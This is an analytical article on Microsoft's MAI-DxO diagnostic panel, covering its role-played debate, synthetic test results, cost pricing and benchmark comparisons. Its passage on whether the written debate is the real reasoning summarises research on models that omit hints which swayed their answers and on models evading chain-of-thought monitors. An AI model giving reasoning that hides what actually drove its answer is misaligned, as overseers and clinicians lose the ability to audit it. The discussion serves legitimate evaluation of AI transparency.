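The preprint describes this quality control as "silent", and Dr. Checklist has no lines in the transcript, so it is the hardest role to assess. Some of its expected work, such as looking for duplicate tests, appears in Dr. Stewardship's lines instead. The model does not seem to keep the five jobs strictly separate, which may not matter much if someone on the panel does each of them.

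### What "several agents" means

News reports describe the panel's makeup differently. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes multiple AI agents working together like a panel of doctors. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), also describes several agents. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes five agents built on a range of language models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* says the system coordinates multiple language models, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* says it combines models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

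In the preprint, "a single language model role-plays five distinct medical personas". The researchers tested MAI-DxO on models from many companies, but they used one model at a time, so a panel running on Gemini had five Gemini doctors. King and Nori's remark about orchestrating multiple models may have added to the impression that GPT and Gemini discuss a patient with each other, but the same announcement describes MAI-DxO as turning "any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians".

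The word "agents" is easier to defend, since Nori and colleagues describe the panel's debate as taking place between "sets of agents with defined roles". But people use the word for arrangements that work very differently.

In the simplest arrangement, the software sends the model one prompt that describes all five roles, and the model writes every part in one reply. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. The model writes Dr. Hypothesis's list before Dr. Challenger's objection, so the objection is never based on the patient's case alone.

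The software could instead call the same model five times with different instructions. It could then control what each doctor sees, and could ask Dr. Challenger for a view of the case before showing it the list. The replies would differ because of the instructions and the randomness in how a model picks its words, but all five would come from a model with the same training.

A debate between different models would add more variety. OpenAI and Google train their models separately, so one may identify a rare disease that the other misses. They would still share some errors, since their training data includes much of the same medical writing.

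One model plays all five doctors in MAI-DxO, according to both the preprint and 字母榜's description of the *Science* version. Two details suggest that the model writes the whole discussion in a single call. In the transcript, the comments of Dr. Test-Chooser, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship appear together in one short message, above the test orders. The preprint also specifies that the optional budget tracker uses a separate call to a language model, which would be an odd detail to mention if every doctor had a separate call too. These details don't prove it, because the software could have collected the comments from several calls before printing them.

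The ensemble runs several complete panels independently on the same case, and another panel then chooses the final diagnosis. None of the configurations in the preprint has models from different companies debating one case.

The panel's agreement is stronger evidence if its doctors make independent mistakes. Suppose five doctors each get 70% of cases right and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it will be right 70% of the time, no better than one doctor. Five personas of one model are probably much closer to making the same mistakes than independent ones, particularly if they can all read what the others have written.

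The doctors in MAI-DxO have different jobs and do not vote. In the preprint, only Dr. Hypothesis ranks diseases, while the others criticise the list, choose tests or check the work. This differs from 박's report, in which each AI doctor puts forward a diagnosis. The panel that "reaches consensus" in the preprint is one model playing every role, so its consensus should reassure a patient less than agreement among five human doctors would.

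An argument of this kind can still help if the model has learned something but failed to use it. GPT-5 missed the scurvy when it worked alone and found it when it played the panel. Its weights were the same both times, so they must already have encoded that a gastric bypass and a diet without fruit can cause scurvy. The roles may have led it to make the connection, but with only one case, the difference could also be chance.

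## How debate becomes a question, a test or a diagnosis

Each time the five doctors confer, they have to settle on a single action. Nori and colleagues call the discussion a "Chain of Debate", a "structured deliberation" between the roles. The name seems to be a play on "chain of thought", the usual term for reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The model normally writes a chain of thought from one point of view, but in a chain of debate it also has to write objections to its own ideas.

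### One round, step by step

Starting from the opening summary of a case, a round goes roughly like this:

1. New findings arrive. In the first round, these are the two or three sentences of the summary. Later, they are the Gatekeeper's latest replies.
2. Dr. Hypothesis revises the list of three diagnoses and their probabilities.
3. Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would separate the diagnoses on the list. The panel can also propose up to five questions.
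4. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis.
5. Dr. Stewardship reviews the cost, while Dr. Checklist looks for errors.
6. The panel agrees on one of three actions: asking questions, ordering tests or giving a diagnosis. It may diagnose only if it is certain enough.
7. If the panel asks or orders something, the Gatekeeper replies and the next round begins. If it diagnoses, the software asks whether it is sure.

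The preprint defines the roles and the three actions but not the order in which the doctors speak. Steps 3 to 5 follow the order in the appendix transcript. Between steps 6 and 7, some configurations also estimate the price of the tests and let the panel cancel them.

The *Science* version seems to use the same loop. 字母榜 describes a discussion that leads to one of the three actions, then another discussion when the results are back. The research leaders told Reuters that the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then moves on to tests, updating its hypotheses throughout. The limit of five questions, the certainty rule and the request for confirmation are known only from the preprint.

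In step 6 the panel "reaches consensus", but the preprint doesn't include a rule for how. Suppose Dr. Challenger wants a biopsy and Dr. Stewardship thinks it's a waste of money. In a hospital, a senior doctor would decide, or the two would argue until one gave way. MAI-DxO has no chair, and one model writes every part, so whatever the model writes next presumably settles the disagreement.

### How many requests fit in a round

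The limits of five questions and three tests are instructions to the model, which follows them literally but sometimes combines several questions into one. In the transcript, it asked exactly five questions each time, but one of them covered chest pain, cough, palpitations, fever, night sweats, weight change, abdominal discomfort and changes in urine or bowel habits. A doctor at the bedside might well ask about these one by one.

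In the preprint's comparison on the 56 test cases, sending requests one at a time instead of in batches cut MAI-DxO's average cost by just over a fifth, from $5,084 to $3,991. Both methods solved 47 cases, or 83.9%, though they may not have solved the same ones. With so few cases, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 72% to 91%, so a real difference of several points between the methods could easily have gone unnoticed. The saving comes to about $61,000 over the whole test set, and a handful of very expensive work-ups could account for a good part of it. A lower cost still makes sense, since a panel that sees each result before choosing the next test can drop the tests it no longer needs.

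Making one request at a time would be slow with a real patient. In the appendix case, the panel made 15 numbered requests for history and six for tests in five turns. Separately, these would have taken 21 turns, and the patient would have waited for test results six times instead of twice. Some of those waits would be for a biopsy, which can take days.

The human doctors in the preprint made one request at a time because the chat interface was easier to use that way. So in the main results, they could react to every reply, while MAI-DxO often could not. This probably put MAI-DxO at a disadvantage on cost.

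### When the panel may stop

The panel can commit to a diagnosis "if certainty exceeds threshold". Nori and colleagues do not give the threshold's value or say how the system measures certainty. The obvious measure is the probability that Dr. Hypothesis gives to the first disease on the list. The rule would then work only if the model's probabilities were accurate. If diagnoses that the model rates at 90% are right 75% of the time, a threshold of 90% will stop the panel too early.

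The choice of threshold also affects when the panel makes a diagnosis. In the invented example from the account of Dr. Hypothesis, disease A had a probability of 0.85 after one positive test, B had 0.11 and C had 0.04. A panel with a threshold of 0.8 would diagnose A immediately, while one with a threshold of 0.95 would order another test.

Suppose that the next test has the same error rates as the first and that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It has a 79% chance of coming back positive, which would raise A to 0.97 and let the stricter panel stop. If it came back negative, B would edge ahead of A, by 0.43 to 0.41. The panel would then name A after a positive result and B after a negative one, and its chance of being right would be

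0.90 × 0.849 + 0.80 × 0.113 ≈ 0.855

Without the second test, its chance of being right was 0.849. The stricter panel paid for a test that made it much more confident in most cases but improved its accuracy by only about half a percentage point. If the test cost $1,000, each extra correct diagnosis would cost more than $150,000.

The older programs for sequential diagnosis would have caught this, because they stopped when no remaining test was worth its price. However, a program that looks only one test ahead can miss the value of a test that hardly improves the diagnosis by itself but makes a later test more useful. Here, a negative result would leave A and B almost level, and a third test that separated them well might then be very useful. A fixed threshold is cruder, but it keeps the panel searching in situations like this.

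After the system gives a diagnosis in the transcript, it receives a message that begins, "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" The message prompts it to check whether it has considered all the relevant diseases and whether another question or specialized test would help. The system should prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests, but it may order expensive ones to confirm the diagnosis or rule it out. It should not repeat a test. If the diagnosis still seems doubtful, the system can ask more questions or order more tests. Otherwise, it gives the diagnosis again.

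This message is a second guard against premature closure. It does no harm when the system repeats its answer, but it could lead the system to abandon a correct diagnosis. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time before the message. If the message leads it to correct a tenth of its wrong diagnoses, it gains 2 percentage points. If it also abandons one in 50 of its correct diagnoses, it loses 1.6 points, leaving a net gain of 0.4. The preprint does not report how often MAI-DxO reopened a case or how it performed without the message.

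### A case from the first question to the diagnosis

The appendix case of the 63-year-old woman shows most of these steps. MAI-DxO began with open questions about what had brought her in, how the problem had developed, her other symptoms, her medicines and her past operations. She had been short of breath on exertion for two months and needed three pillows to sleep, because lying flat made her breathing worse. Her legs and abdomen were swollen. Heart failure is the usual explanation for these symptoms, but it would not readily explain why she was also very thirsty and passing a lot of urine. She had started taking desmopressin eight days earlier. It replaces a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water.

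The second set of questions was mostly about autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The panel asked about dry eyes, swollen salivary glands, stiff joints, rashes and fingers that change colour in the cold. It also asked about her work, travel, smoking and family. The panel learned that she had rheumatoid arthritis and that her son had lupus, another autoimmune disease, but the replies gave it few other leads.

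In the third set of questions, the panel returned to the desmopressin, asking how much urine she passed and whether her doctors had diagnosed diabetes insipidus, a disorder in which the body cannot retain water. They had, and had traced it to a shortage of the hormone that desmopressin replaces. This is a good example of sequential diagnosis, since nobody would think to ask why she was taking desmopressin before seeing it on her medication list.

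The panel also asked whether she had had any scans. The reply described thickened tissue around both kidneys and along the aorta, the body's main artery, as well as a bulky pancreas and fluid around the heart and lungs. According to the preprint, the Gatekeeper withholds imaging until someone orders it, but here a question about past scans was enough to get the findings of two CT examinations and an MRI. A real doctor would read existing scan reports too, but this means one well-chosen question can replace several expensive orders.

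By this point, the pattern suggested a few diseases. Tissue encasing the kidneys and aorta, combined with diabetes insipidus, is typical of Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of histiocytes. IgG4-related disease can look very similar, and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, can also surround organs with tissue.

The panel ranked IgG4-related disease first and ordered an initial set of blood tests. The patient's IgG4 level was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86. Both measures of inflammation were high, which fitted all three diseases.

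After the normal IgG4 result, the panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first and IgG4-related disease last. Bayes' rule can produce a change this large from one blood test with ordinary numbers. Suppose the probabilities had been 50% for IgG4-related disease, 30% for Erdheim-Chester disease and 20% for lymphoma, and that the level is normal in 35% of patients with IgG4-related disease and in 95% of patients with either of the others. These invented figures give new probabilities of 44% for Erdheim-Chester disease, 29% for lymphoma and 27% for IgG4-related disease, which matches the panel's new order. At 44%, the leading disease is still less likely than not, so the question remains unsettled.

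To try to settle the diagnosis, the panel ordered a CT-guided needle biopsy of the tissue around the kidney and asked the laboratory to stain the sample for proteins that identify different kinds of cell. It also ordered the leg X-rays and a test of the biopsy tissue for BRAF V600E, a mutation that drives cells to multiply. The mutation is common in Erdheim-Chester disease, and doctors can treat patients who have it with drugs that block its effect.

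All the results supported the same diagnosis. The system diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease and repeated that answer after the message asking whether it was sure. Its answer matched the published diagnosis.

### Taking out the invented results

The transcript labels each reply as real or synthetic, although the system could not see the labels while it worked. Of the 21 replies, 12 were synthetic. Among the test results, the split was even:

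| Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IgG4 level | Normal | Synthetic |
| Blood count and metabolic panel | Normal white cells and kidney function | Real |
| Two measures of inflammation | Both high | Real |
| Biopsy of tissue near the kidney | Histiocytes typical of Erdheim-Chester disease | Synthetic |
| X-rays of thigh and shin bones | Hardening of the bone shafts in both legs | Synthetic |
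| BRAF V600E | Mutation present in the histiocytes | Real |

The result that changed the ranking was therefore invented, and so were two of the three that confirmed the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper had the diagnosis in its prompt when it wrote them. In its second debate, the panel had specified that Erdheim-Chester disease would be proved by foamy histiocytes that tested positive for the protein CD68 and negative for the protein CD1a. The synthetic biopsy report contained exactly that. One would expect such a textbook description from a model that was given the answer, but real biopsies are often less clear. For example, the tissue may be mostly scar, so doctors have to take a second sample.

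Much of the example still holds because the BRAF result was real. It came from the published case, which reported the mutation in "lesional histiocytes", meaning that the original doctors had found abnormal histiocytes in a tissue sample. That alone rules out most other diagnoses, including IgG4-related disease and ordinary lymphoma, which do not produce histiocytes with this mutation. The main alternative would be Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a related disease that can carry the same mutation and whose cells normally test positive for CD1a. The scans were also real, and the tissue they showed wrapped around the kidneys and aorta fits Erdheim-Chester disease much better.

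Someone working only from the real replies would therefore probably reach the same diagnosis, but perhaps by a different route. The panel ordered the BRAF test after the synthetic IgG4 result had put Erdheim-Chester disease at the top of its list. If the IgG4 level had been inconclusive, the panel might still have ordered a biopsy, since all three diseases usually need one, but it might not have tested for the BRAF mutation.

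The labels are imprecise. One reply marked as synthetic mentions the woman's two months of dry mouth, which had already appeared in a real reply. The Gatekeeper evidently mixes facts from the file with invented ones, and the whole reply gets a single label. The diabetes insipidus may be another example. The reply confirming it was marked as synthetic, but the thirst and heavy urination were real, so the diagnosis could well have been in the file.

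The case is a useful demonstration of procedure. The panel took a history before ordering anything, followed up on an unexpected medicine, changed its leading diagnosis when a result counted against it, and obtained tissue before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers ran the case on the day it was published, so the model could not have learned the answer from the journal's report.

This example is very weak evidence of accuracy. Nori and colleagues chose to print one success, and a system that solved only a small minority of hard cases could produce one just as impressive. They also do not show how the same model did on this case without the panel. Erdheim-Chester disease was already second on the list before the first test, and a strong model might have thought of it from the opening summary and a few questions. If so, the five roles could have made the work-up tidier without affecting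 the diagnosis.

### Whether the written debate is the real reasoning

The transcript contains surprisingly little debate. The system sent seven messages, and only the two that ordered tests include any discussion, in each case under 100 words. The three sets of questions and the final diagnosis have no explanation.

The two discussions also contain no disagreement that changes anything. In both, a summary names the decisive test before any doctor speaks, and Dr. Stewardship approves everything. The discussions could be read as records of an earlier debate.

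If the researchers used o3 for this case, as they did for their main results, the model reasoned privately before it wrote each message, and OpenAI does not release that reasoning in full. The model may have simulated a long argument between the doctors there and written only the outcome in the transcript. It is equally possible that it reasoned in a single voice and wrote the doctors' lines afterwards to follow the prompt.

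Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

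A diagnostic panel could be influenced in a similar way, although those models are now old and a hint in an exam question is artificial. If the wording of a synthetic reply suggests the answer, or the model recognizes a case from its training data, Dr. Hypothesis could move the right disease up the list and give a plausible medical reason. Nothing in the debate would reveal the real reason for the change.

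*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more encouraging. It distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem from reasoning that only accompanies an answer. When a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, the models tested had great difficulty hiding what they were doing. By this argument, MAI-DxO's debate should be most trustworthy in cases that the model cannot solve without it. The Erdheim-Chester case may not be one of them, given how early the disease appeared on the list.

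*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that an observer could generally predict a model's behaviour better when the model's written reasoning was longer. This is a reason to be cautious about a 90-word debate, especially if there is a much longer text behind it.

Researchers could directly test whether the debate affects the model's decisions by deleting Dr. Challenger's objection, or replacing it with a mistaken one, and letting the model continue from there. If it still ordered the same medical tests, the objection probably had no effect on that choice. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with ordinary written reasoning, cutting it short or inserting errors. They found that how much the models depended on their reasoning varied widely from task to task. Nobody has published such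 a test of MAI-DxO.

King and Nori expect orchestrators to make medical AI more transparent and easier to audit. This is a reasonable claim about the system's actions, because the transcript records every question, order and reply. A doctor could check afterwards whether the panel had skipped an obvious test or ignored a result. The reasons given by the five simulated doctors deserve less trust, but they can still be compared with what the system did. For example, Dr. Test-Chooser gave liver problems as one reason for including a metabolic panel in the first test order. The system then ordered the basic version, which does not measure liver function, and none of the five doctors pointed out the mismatch.

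## Cost control and the five configurations

SDBench adds up the cost of each work-up as well as grading the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues included the cost partly to deter diagnosticians from ordering every available scan and biopsy until one of them gave the answer. Harsha Nori, the head of AI at Microsoft AI Health, told Reuters that the team also measures "how judiciously and carefully" the system goes through a work-up, which in practice means measuring how much it spends. The total covers the patient's care but not the computing, which cost about 15 cents per case with o3.

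### Pricing a case

In the preprint, a visit to the doctor costs a flat $300, which covers the physical examination and any number of questions. The visit ends when the diagnostician orders a test, so asking another question after seeing the results seems to cost another $300. The fee is the same when the diagnostician is an AI system, although no doctor sees the patient.

Pricing the tests takes more work because diagnosticians order them in their own words. A language model translates each order into Current Procedural Terminology codes, which American doctors and hospitals use on their bills. A complicated order can need several codes. The biopsy in the Erdheim-Chester case, for example, would probably need separate codes for the needle procedure, the CT guidance, the pathologist's examination and the protein stains. The software then looks up the codes in a 2023 price list that a large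 US health system published under federal transparency rules.

The software found codes for more than 98% of the orders, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest. Doctors in the preprint ordered 7.2 tests per case on average, so if the unmatched orders were spread evenly, at most about one in seven of their work-ups included an estimated price. The preprint does not report whether billing experts checked that the codes were correct.

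American hospitals publish several prices for the same test, including a list price, a cash price and the rates they have negotiated with insurers. Nori and colleagues do not specify which they used. List prices can be much higher than negotiated ones, so the choice could greatly affect how expensive a test looks next to a $300 visit.

Suppose a patient has had a fever and a cough for three weeks. The cause is histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that people can catch from bat droppings in caves. One diagnostician asks about travel and hobbies at the start, hears about a caving trip, and orders a chest X-ray and a urine test for the fungus. Another asks only about the symptoms at first, orders an X-ray and a CT scan, and asks about hobbies later.

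| Item | Asks about hobbies first | Asks about hobbies later |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | $300 | $300 |
| Chest X-ray | $150 | $150 |
| Chest CT scan | – | $1,200 |
| Second visit | – | $300 |
| Urine test for the fungus | $120 | $120 |
| Total | $570 | $2,070 |

Asking about hobbies at the first visit adds no cost because the $300 fee already covers it. Asking later costs another $300, on top of the price of a scan that the answer would have made unnecessary.

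Questions were also cheap for the doctors in the preprint, who averaged 6.6 questions and a bill of $2,963 per case. If they paid for one visit per case, a question cost them about $45 and a test about $370. In the hand sanitizer case, MAI-DxO asked the important question before ordering anything, and its total bill was $795, of which less than $500 went to tests.

Rewarding early questions is reasonable, since a good history often makes tests unnecessary, but the visit rule seems too harsh on late questions. A hospital doctor who sees an odd result can go back and ask the patient about it for almost nothing. Under the benchmark's rule, that short conversation costs twice as much as the X-ray in the example.

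### Dr. Stewardship and the budget tracker

MAI-DxO has two separate ways to control its spending. One is Dr. Stewardship, a role in the panel's debate that argues for cheaper tests and doesn't need exact prices. In the Erdheim-Chester transcript, it approved the first set of blood tests as "all low-cost" without giving a figure.

The budget tracker is an optional call to a language model outside the debate. After the panel chooses its tests, but before it orders them, the tracker estimates the panel's spending so far and the cost of each new test. The panel can then cancel some of the tests.

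Suppose the panel has a budget of $1,500 for the patient with the cough. It has spent $300 on a visit and now proposes the X-ray and the CT scan. Dr. Stewardship might accept the scan as expensive but informative. The tracker would then show that the two tests cost $1,350, bringing the total to $1,650, so the panel would probably keep the X-ray and cancel the scan. The preprint doesn't specify whether the software enforces the budget or only informs the panel that it is about to exceed it.

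Nori and colleagues also do not explain whether the tracker uses the same price list as the final bill. If it does, a budgeted panel has a rough estimate of its bill before it orders a test. The preprint mentions no such estimate for the doctors, who could order as many tests as they liked. Part of the difference in spending between the doctors and a budgeted panel may therefore come from the panel's better access to price information rather than better judgment about which tests to order.

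### What each configuration switches on

The preprint describes five configurations of MAI-DxO. All of them use the same orchestration, with some abilities turned on or off.

| Configuration | Questions | Tests | Budget tracker | Panels per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant answer | No | No | No | One |
| Questions only | Yes | No | No | One |
| Budgeted | Yes | Yes | Yes | One |
| No budget | Yes | Yes | No | One |
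| Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No | Several, plus one that chooses the diagnosis |

In the instant answer configuration, the panel names a disease after reading only the two or three sentences that open the case. This is a useful control because a high score would suggest that the opening summaries reveal too much or that the model has memorized the published cases.

The questions-only panel costs $300 per case, the price of one visit. It might have solved the hand sanitizer case, since the patient admitted drinking it, though it could not have ordered the test that confirmed the poisoning. It would have more trouble with diseases that doctors can confirm only with a tissue sample, but it could still ask about earlier scans, as the panel did in the Erdheim-Chester case.

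The researchers can set any spending limit in the "budgeted" configuration. As they lowered it, both cost and accuracy fell. In the setting they highlight, MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of the 304 NEJM cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396.

The no-budget panel, which Nori and colleagues treat as the standard version, has no tracker and no spending limit. It still considers cost, because Dr. Stewardship takes part in the debate. It was right in 81.9% of cases at an average cost of $4,735 per case. Compared with the highlighted budgeted setting, it solved about six more cases out of 304 and cost almost twice as much, which comes to nearly $120,000 extra for each additional correct diagnosis.

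### Several panels on one patient

The ensemble consists of separate no-budget panels and a further panel that selects the best of their diagnoses. The preprint doesn't give the number of panels or explain how the last one decides. It doesn't describe a majority vote, so the last panel could presumably choose a diagnosis that only one panel reached, based on a convincing biopsy result, over a different one that two panels agreed on.

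The ensemble's bill includes every test ordered by any panel, but counts each test only once. Suppose three panels examine the patient with the cough and all order the $150 X-ray. Two also order the $1,200 CT scan, and one orders the $120 urine test. Charging for every order would come to $2,970, but charging once for each test comes to $1,470.

With o3, the ensemble was right in 85.5% of cases at an average cost of $7,184. That is only about 1.5 times the cost of a single no-budget panel, so the panels must have ordered many of the same tests. If each panel spent as much as one working alone, duplicates would have made up about a quarter of the combined bill for two panels, and a larger share for more than two.

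Charging once for a duplicate test makes sense, because a hospital wouldn't repeat a scan to give each doctor a copy. But the rule may charge too little when the result is synthetic. If each panel has a separate conversation with the Gatekeeper, the Gatekeeper could generate slightly different results for the same test. The ensemble would then receive several versions of a blood test but be charged for one. The preprint does not mention sharing synthetic results between panels.

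The ensemble also gives up some of the benefit of working in steps. If one panel's biopsy settles the diagnosis, the other panels don't receive the result and may continue ordering scans. A real patient would have to undergo every test any panel ordered. Compared with one no-budget panel, the ensemble solved about 11 more cases, at an extra cost of roughly $68,000 per additional case.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

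Nori and colleagues compare the configurations on a Pareto frontier because the best choice depends on both accuracy and cost. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as accurate and costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. The frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Moving along it means paying more for higher accuracy or giving up accuracy to save money.

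The *Science* paper gives new figures for the NEJM cases, including doctors working open-book, with textbooks and the internet. The preprint's doctors worked closed-book.

| Paper | Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |
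| Preprint | Closed-book doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| *Science* | MAI-DxO, lowest-cost setting of the three | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| *Science* | MAI-DxO, middle setting | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| *Science* | MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| *Science* | Open-book doctors | 36.1% | $4,725 |

The three *Science* settings only partly match the five in the preprint. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes the setting with 81% accuracy as "cost-optimized", so it is probably a budgeted panel, and the $1,303 setting may be a budgeted panel with a lower limit. The most accurate setting could be a no-budget panel or an ensemble. It costs 2.4 times as much as the middle setting, while in the preprint the no-budget panel costs 2.0 times as much as the highlighted budgeted panel and the ensemble costs 3.0 times as much. At the preprint's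 prices, instant answer and questions only would cost far too little to be any of the three.

Costs are hard to compare between the two papers. The doctors' average cost rose from $2,963 to $4,725, perhaps because they thought of more tests after reading about a disease. Different doctors, cases or prices could also have raised it.

In the *Science* results, the middle setting is more than twice as accurate as the open-book doctors and costs 53% less. The lowest-cost setting also beats them on both measures, costing 72% less. The most accurate setting, however, costs $706 more per case than the doctors, or about 15%.

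News coverage often misses this distinction. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports higher accuracy and lower estimated testing costs on both sets of cases. Reuters reports that diagnosis costs less when the orchestrator designs the work-up than when doctors do. On the NEJM cases, the two less expensive settings do cost less than doctors, but the one behind the 83% headline does not. 박 reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO costs a half or a third as much as "existing systems", which seems to mean other AI systems rather than doctors.

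In 2025, King and Nori announced that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed "up to 85%" of cases and added that it reached the correct diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". But the ensemble that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors. On the same 56 cases the doctors saw, the standard panel cost about 70% more than they did. Among the configurations that could order tests, only the budgeted one cost less than the doctors, by about a fifth in the highlighted setting.

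King and Nori could defend "cost-effectively" by dividing each average cost by the share of correct diagnoses. By that measure, the doctors in the preprint spent about $14,900 per correct diagnosis, and the ensemble spent about $8,400. The comparison is fair but limited, because careless work can also produce a low ratio. A questions-only panel that solved only 30% of cases would spend just $1,000 per correct diagnosis.

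A better comparison would include the cost of being wrong. SDBench stops counting when the diagnostician names a disease, but a patient with the wrong diagnosis may need more tests or receive a harmful treatment. If C is the average cost of the work-up, p is the chance of a correct diagnosis and L is the average cost of a wrong one, the expected total is

C + (1 − p) × L

The most accurate *Science* setting breaks even with the open-book doctors when L equals the difference in cost divided by the difference in accuracy:

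L = ($5,431 − $4,725) / (0.832 − 0.361) ≈ $1,500

This setting is less expensive than the doctors overall if a wrong diagnosis costs more than $1,500 on average. In serious illness, a wrong diagnosis could easily exceed that, because a few days in hospital can cost much more.

By the same calculation, the most accurate setting is much harder to justify over the middle one. It costs $3,190 more per case and is 2.3 percentage points more accurate, so L would have to be about $139,000 to justify the extra cost. Missing a treatable cancer could easily do that much harm, but missing an infection that clears up by itself would not. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, since it amounts to about seven cases out of 304. The middle setting would probably be more sensible for many hospitals.

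### What a price leaves out

Nori and colleagues use money partly as a stand-in for other burdens on the patient. This often works. A deep biopsy, for example, costs more than a blood test and is also riskier and more painful. But sometimes the cheaper test is harder on the patient. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back, can cost less than an MRI of the brain, but most patients would prefer the MRI. A system that switched to the puncture to save money would be rated more efficient.

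The bill does not account for delay or availability either. Growing tuberculosis bacteria from a sample is inexpensive but can take weeks, while a genetic test for the same bacteria can give an answer within hours. For a very sick patient, the faster test may be worth almost any difference in price. A small rural hospital may have no MRI scanner, and an insurer may refuse to authorize a scan even when the hospital has one. The preprint acknowledges these omissions, along with the patient's travel costs and the time doctors spend writing reports.

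In reply, Nori and colleagues call their estimates "first-order approximations", or rough figures that should still capture the main differences. They argue that the estimates are useful for comparison because their method is the same for every diagnostician. That argument is convincing if the errors change everyone's bill by a similar proportion. If every test cost half the estimate, the middle *Science* setting would still cost much less than the doctors.

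But a consistent price list can still favour one way of working. In the invented case, lowering the price of the CT scan from $1,200 to $300 would reduce the advantage of asking about hobbies first from $1,500 to $600. A system that asks questions instead of ordering scans will look better wherever scans are expensive. The difference between the most accurate setting and the doctors is $706, less than the price of two and a half visits at the preprint's rate, so another price list could reverse it.

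The cost-estimation algorithm that Microsoft is releasing should let other researchers try different prices. If they had the recorded orders, they could recalculate the bills for the doctors and the no-budget panel. They would need to rerun the cases for a budgeted panel, because it may order different tests when it sees different prices.

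## How much the panel adds to the underlying model

GPT-5 has the same medical knowledge whether it plays five doctors or works alone, so if the panel solves more cases than the model alone, or solves them for less money, the difference comes from the panel or from chance. Microsoft's researchers ran the same models through the same cases twice, once as MAI-DxO and once as a baseline with a short, plain prompt.

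The comparison depends on the plain model's prompt as well as on the panel. Nori and colleagues gave the plain model only a few lines of instructions, mostly about how to format its requests. They didn't mention money, ask for a list of possible diseases, or limit how many tests the model could order at once. They also didn't tell it that adding an unrelated disease to a correct answer would make the answer count as wrong.

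The researchers used a minimal prompt to see how models perform "out-of-the-box", which is a fair way to compare different companies' models. But a model with that prompt is a weak baseline for MAI-DxO, because the developers had 248 cases on which to improve the panel and did not tune the baseline comparably.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with and without the panel

Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, gives the *Science* paper's results for three models on the NEJM cases. The table also includes results for o3 from the preprint.

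| Paper | Underlying model | Plain prompt | With the panel | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | About $8,400 plain, $5,431 with the panel |
| *Science* | GPT-5.5 | About 72% | Almost 87% | Slightly lower with the panel |
| *Science* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% | Not given |
| Preprint | o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | $7,850 plain, $4,735 with the panel |

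On GPT-5, the panel lowered cost much more than it raised accuracy. Its 83% accuracy corresponds to 253 correct diagnoses out of 304, compared with 240 for the plain model, and it cost 35% less. The size of that saving suggests the GPT-5 result came from a single panel rather than an ensemble. On o3, a single no-budget panel cost 40% less than the plain model, while the ensemble cost only 8% less.

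The savings are larger at the less expensive settings. The lowest-cost one solved 242 cases at $1,303 each, which is about the same accuracy as plain GPT-5 for less than a sixth of the cost. This comparison assumes that these settings also ran on GPT-5, which seems likely.

The result was very different with GPT-5.5. The panel added about 15 percentage points, or roughly 45 cases, and the cost hardly changed. Chance can't plausibly explain this gain. Even under the least favourable assumption, that the panel and the plain model never missed the same case, the gain would be about four standard errors from zero.

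Part of the gain comes from the newer model's poor score on its own. Plain GPT-5.5 scored about 7 points lower than plain GPT-5. It spent slightly more than the panel did, so the problem apparently wasn't that it stopped early to save money. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues suggest that a model with a simple prompt may revert to behavior learned in post-training, the later stage of training in which a company shapes it for general use. If it learned to give short answers, for example, its diagnoses could be too vague for the Judge to pass. In that case, a slightly better plain prompt might recover several of the 15 points.

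The panel's accuracy rose from 83% on GPT-5 to almost 87% on GPT-5.5 with no change to its prompts, while the model's accuracy without the panel fell. This is good evidence that a hospital could replace the underlying model without redesigning the panel, but weaker evidence of how much the panel would help, since the benefit was more than three times as large on one OpenAI model as on another.

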